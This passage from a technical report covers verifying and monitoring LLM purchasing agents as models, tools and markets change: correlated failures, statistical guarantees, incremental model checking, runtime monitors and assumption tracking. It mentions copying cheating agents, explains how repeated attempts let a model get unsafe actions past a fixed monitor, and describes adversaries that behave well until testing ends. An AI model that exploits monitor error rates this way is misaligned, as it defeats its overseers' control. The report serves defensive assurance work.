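| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A firm that wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate how often something goes wrong and underestimate the chance of a disaster. If agents copy one another, as the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments did, the average failure rate may also rise, in which case a rate measured on isolated agents is too low.

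Assuming that failures are independent can also make a backup look more reliable than it is. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two agents running the same small model. One failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

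If a job needs both agents to succeed, as in a chain, assuming that their failures are independent predicts success on 38% of tasks, but the measured rate was 60%. If one success is enough, as with a backup, the same assumption predicts 85%, but the measured failures imply 64%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of chains and overestimates that of backups.

Using different models helped only a little. When the second agent ran another company's model, both agents still failed on 33% of tasks. The likely reason, which Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993, is that even programs that separate teams write independently tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

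### When an assumption may be false

A proof about the agent holds only under its assumptions, so the firm has to include its doubts about them. The total chance of harm is

P(harm if they hold) × P(they hold) + P(harm if they fail) × P(they fail).

Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most

P(harm if they hold) + P(they fail).

Suppose the chance of harm is one in a million if the assumptions hold, and the firm estimates a 1% chance that they are false. The overall chance of harm is then at most 1.0001%. A proof that made the one-in-a-million figure a thousand times smaller would still leave this bound at about 1%, so the firm should work on the assumptions instead.

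The balance can change over many purchases. A risk of one in a million per purchase adds up to about 1% over 10,000 purchases. An assumption such as "no order can bypass the payment system" is either true or false for all of them, so the doubt about it stays at 1%. Doubt about an assumption concerning sellers can grow, because each new seller may break it.

The "one in 100" is hard to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They still recommended treating such doubts as probabilities, because the doubts exist whether or not anyone states them. For assumptions about sellers, the firm can keep its own record. If it has checked 300 independent purchases and the final bill always matched the quote, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the probability of a mismatch.

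The firm can also make a false assumption less harmful. If a payment cap would prevent the loss in 95% of the cases where the bill exceeds the quote, those cases add at most 0.05% to the risk instead of 1%. This holds only if the cap does not depend on the same assumption.

### Searching for unforeseen cases

The firm cannot put a probability on an assumption that it doesn't know it has made. Vehicle engineers face the same difficulty, and the standard ISO 21448 gives them a way to organise the search. It covers dangers that come from incomplete requirements or technical limitations, such as a camera that cannot see in fog. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from an engineering software company, explains that the standard divides scenarios by whether they are safe and whether anyone knows about them. For the monitor purchase, the division might look like this:

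| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | One price that includes everything | A handling charge in a footnote |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar kind of quote that the agent would handle correctly | A trick that nobody at the firm has thought of |

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires engineers to evaluate known dangers explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The firm would therefore test footnote charges deliberately and also run a large random sample of realistic purchases. When the sample reveals a new trick, it becomes a known danger, and the firm can write a rule against it.

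Most of the risk may be uncontrolled even when the list of known dangers is long, because the number of scenarios in each category doesn't measure how often they occur or how much harm they do.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next purchase will reveal a new kind of trick. It is a standard method that divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of purchases. If six kinds appeared once each in 2,000 random purchases, the chance is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. The estimate assumes that future purchases resemble past ones, so it will be too low if sellers are inventing new tricks.

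The standard also requires engineers to keep checking after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the example of monitoring whether the original estimate of residual risk was accurate. The standard is less helpful on machine learning. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that safety engineers at a 2024 seminar called its approach "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing machine learning.

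### Recent guarantees for LLM agents

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give statistical guarantees for LLMs and LLM agents. Each guarantee covers only the kind of variation that the method samples:

- *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. For the firm, that would be a single message from a seller, word for word.
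- *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) bounds the chance that an agent picks the wrong tool, using 1,000 trials. The bound applies to one step and to tasks from a stated distribution. A clean record would give about 0.3%, which the firm would still have to add up over all the steps.
- *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The prediction is right for, say, 90% of future prompts, so it may be wrong for most prompts of a rare kind.
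- *CORA* (2026) is for agents that operate a phone. It keeps the rate of harmful actions within a budget that the user sets, by holding back some of the actions the agent proposes.

CORA and the conformal margins for extra charges build on the same family of methods, which assume that new cases are exchangeable with old ones. Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Conformal Selective Acting* that this assumption fails when a model keeps learning from its own results. Their method accumulates evidence in a way that stays valid as the model changes, no matter how often someone checks the results.

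The idea behind it resembles a bet. Suppose the firm wants to show that its agent succeeds in more than 99% of purchases. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, after each purchase, multiplies its money by

1 + λ(y − 0.99),

where *y* is 1 for a good purchase and 0 for a bad one, and λ is the size of the bet. If the chance of success never exceeds 99%, whatever has happened before, the firm cannot expect to gain. The probability that its money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%.

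With λ at 1, each good purchase adds 1% to the firm's money, so the firm reaches $20 after 302 good purchases. A test with a size fixed in advance would need only 299, but this one lets the firm check the result every day and stop whenever it likes. A single bad purchase costs the firm 99% of its money, though. With λ at 0.5, a bad purchase costs only about half, but the firm needs 601 purchases with no bad ones to reach $20.

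*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same idea to let auditors choose each test based on earlier results. The method does not require the purchases to be independent. But reaching $20 is evidence only that the agent's chance of success exceeded 99% at some point during the test, not that it will stay above 99%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also guarantee a minimum success rate for chains of agents that nobody has yet run from end to end. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, the chance that all four succeed on the same task could be anything from 0 to 75%. They measure how often groups of agents succeed together, then calculate the lowest overall success rate that fits the measurements. On 717 tasks with four agents, the guaranteed rate was 24.6% using data on single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding data on groups of three.

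They warn against fitting a standard model of correlation instead, because if the model is wrong, more data only makes the firm more confident in the wrong answer. Their own method still assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the work the agents will do. A firm that can run the whole chain should simply count how often the chain succeeds.

### Testing against simulated sellers

The firm can choose the sellers in its simulations, so it should include several kinds. Some should be honest, some should hide charges, and others should behave well for ten deals and then cheat. A few could be LLM agents instructed to make the buyer overpay by any means, with access to records of earlier runs so that they can improve. Someone outside the development team should also design a few kinds of seller that the developers never see, to test how the agent copes with unfamiliar ones.

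The firm should report the results for each kind of seller separately. Suppose it has 3,000 clean runs, 2,700 with honest sellers and 100 with each of three hostile kinds. The limit is 0.1% for this mixture but 3% for each hostile kind. If half the sellers in the real market belonged to one hostile kind, the limit would be roughly 1.6%. If the firm instead had 750 clean runs with each of the four kinds, the limit would be 0.4% for each kind and for any mixture of them.

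The firm cannot learn from simulations how common each kind of seller is, or how the agent will deal with kinds that nobody simulated. If the simulated sellers run on the same model as the buyer, they may also never try the tricks that the buyer would miss. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite test cannot bound the harm from someone who behaves normally until the test ends and changes afterwards, so the firm must keep observing its agent's purchases.

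## Keeping the analysis valid as agents learn and populations change

The firm may have proved that its buying agent keeps to the price limit and tested it on 3,000 simulated purchases. Both results describe the agent and the market as they were at the time. Since then, the firm may have installed a newer language model, the agent may have saved notes from past negotiations, and new sellers may have arrived. Repeating every proof and test after every change would be safe but slow, so it helps to know which results each change can affect.

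### Rovers that change their own plans

Gordon studied this problem in 2000 with agents much simpler than LLM agents. Each follows a finite-state plan, which lists the agent's possible states, the actions it may take in each, and the conditions for moving between states. A model checker verifies the plans before deployment. In the field, the agents adapt their plans through small random changes, and one agent rechecks the plans after each change. If the check fails, the agents try a different change or repair the plan.

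Gordon's example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The far rover collects samples and hands them to a courier rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander receives samples and data, transmits data to Earth or pauses. The plans must satisfy two properties:

- The courier never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

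The model checker confirmed that the original plans satisfy both. Now suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its permitted actions. Both properties still hold, because the agents can do nothing that they could not do before. (The mission suffers, of course, since a lander that never transmits sends nothing to Earth.)

A different change breaks the first property. In the original plan, the lander switches from transmitting to receiving after it has transmitted while the courier was receiving. Suppose it learns to stay in its transmitting state instead. The table shows one step under each plan.

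| | Far rover | Courier | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | Collecting | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Action | Deliver | Receive | Transmit |
| Next state, original plan | Delivering | Delivering | Receiving |
| Next state, changed plan | Delivering | Delivering | Transmitting |

The original plan now allows the lander only to receive, as it should. With the changed plan, the lander may transmit again while the courier can only deliver, so transmission and delivery can happen at once. The lander's plan looks safe on its own, since staying in the same state seems harmless. The violation appears only when the model checker combines the three plans.

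### Changes that need no new check

Gordon proved that some kinds of change always preserve certain properties. The results depend on whether all the agents follow one joint plan or each follows its own.

| Change to a plan | "Never" property, joint plan | "Eventually" property, joint plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or transition, or narrow its condition | Safe | Safe | Safe |
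| Redirect an action along an existing transition, or make the agent stay put | Safe | Check again | Check again |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Check again | Check again | Check again |

Removal is safe because every trace of the new plan was already a trace of the old one, so any property that all the old traces satisfied still holds for the new plan.

Redirecting an action in a joint plan makes no new action or state reachable, so it cannot break a "never" property. But it can create an endless loop. If the agents learn to stay in a state they used to leave, they may wait there forever, and something that was supposed to happen eventually never does. With separate plans, redirecting can also bring the agents into a new combination of states, as happened when the lander stayed put.

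The proof about removing actions covers only agents that keep running. A plan that has lost too many actions may get stuck, and a plan with no complete traces trivially satisfies every property. Gordon therefore notes that the agent must also check that its new plan is not empty.

### Checking only what changed

Gordon developed faster checks for the remaining changes. The general method rebuilds only the joint states that include the changed part of the plan. It then searches from those that the agents could already reach, starting with the changed action, because everything before that action is the same as in the earlier proof. This search finds every new violation of the properties in the example.

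If the agents have a joint plan and widen the condition on one transition, checking a "never" property takes even less work, because the only test is whether the newly permitted action is itself forbidden. For an "eventually" property, a few similar tests can show that a change is safe, but they also reject some safe changes.

Gordon timed these methods on three agents with 25 or 45 states each and 12 joint actions. The program generated random plans that satisfied a given property, made one random change and checked them again. Each figure in the table is the average of 30 runs with 45 states per agent.

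| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action redirected, separate plans | Never | 0.40 s | 0.002 s |
| One action redirected, separate plans | Eventually | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| One condition widened, joint plan | Never | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| One condition widened, joint plan | Eventually | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

The last row is the source of Gordon's best-known result, a speed-up of about half a billion times. The comparison makes the fast check look better than it is, for two reasons. The full check spent much of its time tracing the errors it found, more than 12,000 per run on average, while the fast check only accepted or rejected the change. Half of the fast check's verdicts were also wrong, all of them rejections of safe changes. With 25 states, a third were wrong. Gordon replies that an agent can try a long series of changes in the time one full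 check takes, which is a good answer if some useful change passes the tests. The general method gave no false alarms in these runs, but it took 2,424 seconds in the same case, hardly less than the full check.

The plans were also small. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, fewer than the number of possible combinations of 17 yes-or-no beliefs. Gordon's method assumes that agents take turns learning and make one change at a time, and it does not handle random behaviour or deadlines.

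### What carries over to LLM agents

The result about removal applies to any agent because it concerns traces, not how the agent produces them. If a firm takes away a tool or lowers a permission, and software outside the model enforces the change, the agent can do only what it could already do. Every safety property that held for all its possible actions therefore still holds.

Retraining, by contrast, changes billions of parameters at once, and nobody can tell from their values whether the new model has lost behaviours, gained them or both. Even adding an instruction such as "be more careful" may lead the agent to take actions it never took before, so a change does not count as a removal of behaviours just because it was intended to narrow them.

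Researchers have applied to neural networks Gordon's idea of reusing earlier verification work. A verifier often splits a proof about a network into many cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the earlier division into cases after an update that leaves the network's architecture unchanged. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results when the property changes but the network stays the same. Neither method makes large language models practical to verify, because even the first proof is infeasible.

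A more promising approach is to prove properties that hold for any parameter values. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu et al., 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes an agent's program, which then calls other models. Each call has a contract, and if the output breaks it, the software rejects the output and calls the model again. After too many failures, it uses a fallback that a verifier has already approved. The verifier then proves that the whole program meets its specification for all values of the models' parameters, so later training cannot invalidate the proof.

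Their agents broke no constraints in any of four types of task. An agent using the small model Qwen3-8B passed 52.6% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, more than a rival system using the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The proof depends on checkers that people supply and trust. A contract can therefore require a refund to follow the airline's rules, but it can require a reply to be wise only if someone can write a program that recognises wisdom.

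### When a new model can sit behind an old monitor

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when the firm can replace its language model without repeating the proof about its monitor.

Suppose the monitor uses a statistical test to judge whether a quote hides a charge, and the test wrongly approves 5% of bad quotes. If the model gives up after one rejection, a bad quote gets through 5% of the time. A more persistent model might try ten bad quotes in turn. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

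1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 50 attempts, it is 92%. The monitor and its error rate on any single quote are unchanged, but the new model has made the system much less safe without any hostile intent.

Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee about unsafe approvals holds for every model only if it covers the whole set of actions the monitor would approve at a given moment. The monitor must keep the probability that at least one of these actions is unsafe below the stated level. The guarantee then holds however often the model tries and however cleverly it chooses, provided that the model has no other route to the tools and cannot influence which actions the monitor approves.

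The $180 price limit passes this test if the order form and the payment system supply the price. It fails if the monitor relies on the language model to report the full price, because a new model may misread quotes that the old one read correctly. The same reasoning applies to the other changes in the table.

| Change | Proof that no order exceeds $180 a unit | Measured rate of bad purchases |
|---|---|---|
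| New model, same monitor | Stands | Void |
| Tool or permission removed | Stands | Test again, since the agent may use other tools more |
| New tool that can spend money | Void until its orders also pass through the monitor | Void |
| New permission to approve extra charges | Void | Void |
| Different code or rules in the monitor | Void | Void |
| Sellers start adding charges after acceptance | Stands for the order, but says nothing about the final bill | Void |

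Removing a permission can still cause problems if the agent needs it to stay safe. If the refund agent can no longer refer customers to a person, it may have no permitted way to close a case without breaking a promise. The firm should therefore check the agent's fallbacks whenever it removes a permission.

### Agents that update themselves

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that change their own weights, memories, tool definitions, skills or workflow rules as they work. A note in memory can affect behaviour as much as new weights. If the buying agent records that "this seller's quotes always include delivery", it may stop checking whether they do.

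It helps to check each update before the agent adopts it, but an ordinary check may miss harmful updates. *DoppelVet* (2026) studies pairs of updates that the agent's own verifier cannot distinguish but that lead to different safety outcomes. Over ten rounds of self-updating, comparative checks before each update took effect reduced the share of trajectories that became less safe from 30.39% to 0.43%.

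Each time an agent's update is tested, there is another chance of error. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) therefore limits the total error rate across the whole series of updates. For example, the first test could have an error rate of 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The design also freezes the main model and lets the agent change only a small add-on and the versioned software around the model, which leaves less to check. Each evaluation was run only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

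The firm should also be able to reverse an update. *EvoUndo* (2026) tests whether an agent's lasting changes to its surrounding software can later be removed and the earlier state restored. Restoring the software does not cancel an order the agent placed in the meantime.

### Changes that come from outside

The agent's surroundings can change even if nobody modifies the agent. When new agents arrive, a proof that covers any number of agents still holds if the model includes their type, but it may not hold otherwise. Departures can also invalidate the analysis. If the marketplace's inspector leaves and nobody else enforces the $10 cap on extra charges, the firm can no longer rely on the cap.

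Agents may also develop their own rules. Reid and colleagues warn that informal patterns become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and can outlast the agents that started them. They report that agents in AI Village, a long-running experiment, set up a public contact page for other agents and revised its conventions after misunderstandings. Such conventions can be useful. But suppose sellers' agents come to treat "sounds good" as acceptance of an offer. A proof that the firm commits itself only through its order form would still be correct about the firm's software, but sellers might ship goods and bill the firm for deals it never meant to make.

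Tools are another source of change, and other agents now help to write many of them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study cited by Reid and colleagues, examined 19,388 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Among newly created servers, the share that showed signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Across all the servers in the study, the share was 28%.

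Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its public records contained even one piece of evidence, such as a coding agent listed as co-author or a settings file for one, so a person may still have written most of the code. The method misses AI help that nobody labelled, so the true share with some assistance is probably higher. Some of the rise may also come from better labelling.

For the firm, the number of new tools may matter more than who wrote them. Stein found about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578. The study did not track changes to individual servers, which could invalidate the firm's analysis. If the firm checked a price-comparison tool in March and its publisher changes it in April, the firm has not checked the new version. Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers sign their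 releases cryptographically. A signature lets the agent confirm who published a version and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed tool may still be faulty. The firm should therefore allow only the exact version it has checked and treat each update as a new tool.

### Watching the assumptions

To notice such changes in time, the firm can list every assumption behind its proofs and estimates and give each an observable sign of failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends also specifying how often to check the sign, what value counts as a failure, what response must follow and by when, and who has the authority to resolve the matter. Some of this work can be automated. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) turns the assumptions in a robot's formal specification into a monitor that reports which ones the environment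 has violated.

The response should be decided in advance, because an agent in the middle of a deal may otherwise carry on while people discuss what to do. It can stop, narrow its actions to those that don't depend on the failed assumption, or wait while somebody re-verifies the part in question. For the buying agent, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
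| Every payment passes through the monitor | The bank reports a payment that the monitor did not record | Stop all purchases |
| The order tool is the version the firm checked | Its digital fingerprint differs | Re-verify before the next order |
| The language model is the one the firm tested | The provider reports a new version | Narrow to small orders until new tests are complete |
| Sellers bill what they quoted | A bill exceeds the quote | Narrow to sellers who accept payment after delivery and inspection |
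| The agent knows its current spending limit | Its copy differs from the owner's record, or the record is unavailable | Stop making commitments |

A warning sign is useful only if it appears early enough. If bills arrive 30 days after an order and the agent places ten orders a day, it can place 300 more before the firm sees the first overcharge. The firm can cap the number of unpaid orders to keep the possible loss acceptable while it waits.

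Some failures are gradual. If the monitor used to block one order in 100 and now blocks one in ten, something about the agent or the sellers has changed, even though no limit has been broken. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, not how the probability of failure has changed. The firm can calculate that change itself. For instance, one mismatch in 300 bills raises the upper limit on the mismatch rate from 1% to about 1.6%, which may or may not change the firm's decision.

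Monitoring can also fail, for instance when information is stale, thresholds are wrong, or there are so many alerts that people ignore them. Some assumptions cannot be monitored because nothing observable shows whether they hold. For example, the firm cannot observe whether a seller secretly plans to leave the market, so it should either avoid relying on the seller staying or count that doubt as part of its residual risk.

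### A spending limit that changes during a negotiation

The agent with the outdated spending limit, an example from Reid and colleagues, shows how a small assumption can void a proof. Maintenance problems stretch its negotiation for server hardware over several days, and meanwhile the owner lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the company's access-management system. Suppose the agent, which read its limit only at the start, then agrees a price of $15,000:

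| Day | Event | Owner's record | Agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Agent reads its limit | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tuesday | Owner corrects the limit | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Wednesday | Agent agrees to pay $15,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The designer may have correctly proved that

price ≤ agent's copy.

The owner wants the price to stay at or below the limit in the owner's record, which is guaranteed only if the copy of that limit is never higher than the record. That stopped being true on Tuesday, when the owner lowered the limit but the copy kept the old value. If the owner had raised the limit instead, the old copy would only have made the agent too cautious. The danger therefore comes from lowering limits, which people usually consider safe. A lower limit does not restrict the agent until it reaches the software that enforces it.

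Improving the monitor does not help if it reads only the agent's copy of the limit. That copy shows $20,000 whether or not the owner has changed the limit, so the monitor approves the $15,000 deal with the same probability *q* in both cases. If the limit is now $10,000, the chance of a forbidden purchase is *q*. If it is still $20,000, the chance of refusing a permitted purchase is 1 − *q*. These two error probabilities always add up to 1. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that they add up to at least 1 − δ if the monitor's information differs between the two situations by at most δ on a standard measure. The monitor therefore needs to get the current limit from the owner's record.

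The company could have the agent refresh its copy every hour, but if the owner lowered the limit, the agent might exceed it for up to an hour, long enough to close many deals. Reading the record just before each order leaves a much smaller gap, though the owner could still lower the limit between the check and the order. To close that gap, the payment system should compare the price with the owner's record and commit the money in a single step, as the refund monitors do with a customer's running total. Every order then respects the limit in force when the company commits to it, and the proof remains valid when the limit changes because it no longer assumes a fixed limit.

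The company also has to deal with offers that are already open. If the agent offered $15,000 on Monday and the seller accepts on Wednesday, the payment system will reject the order, but the seller may believe there is a deal. The agent should make every offer subject to a final confirmation, and withdraw any offer above the new limit as soon as the owner lowers it. It can then keep negotiating below $10,000. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before deals take effect, so that the owner could cancel a purchase that got through anyway.

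If the owner's record is unavailable, the agent should stop committing money rather than use its old copy. The company will lose some good deals during outages. A reduction in the limit should take effect at once, while an increase should need the owner's approval through a channel that neither the agent nor a seller can use. Before launch, the company can test these rules by lowering the limit in the middle of a simulated negotiation, and again while the record is offline.
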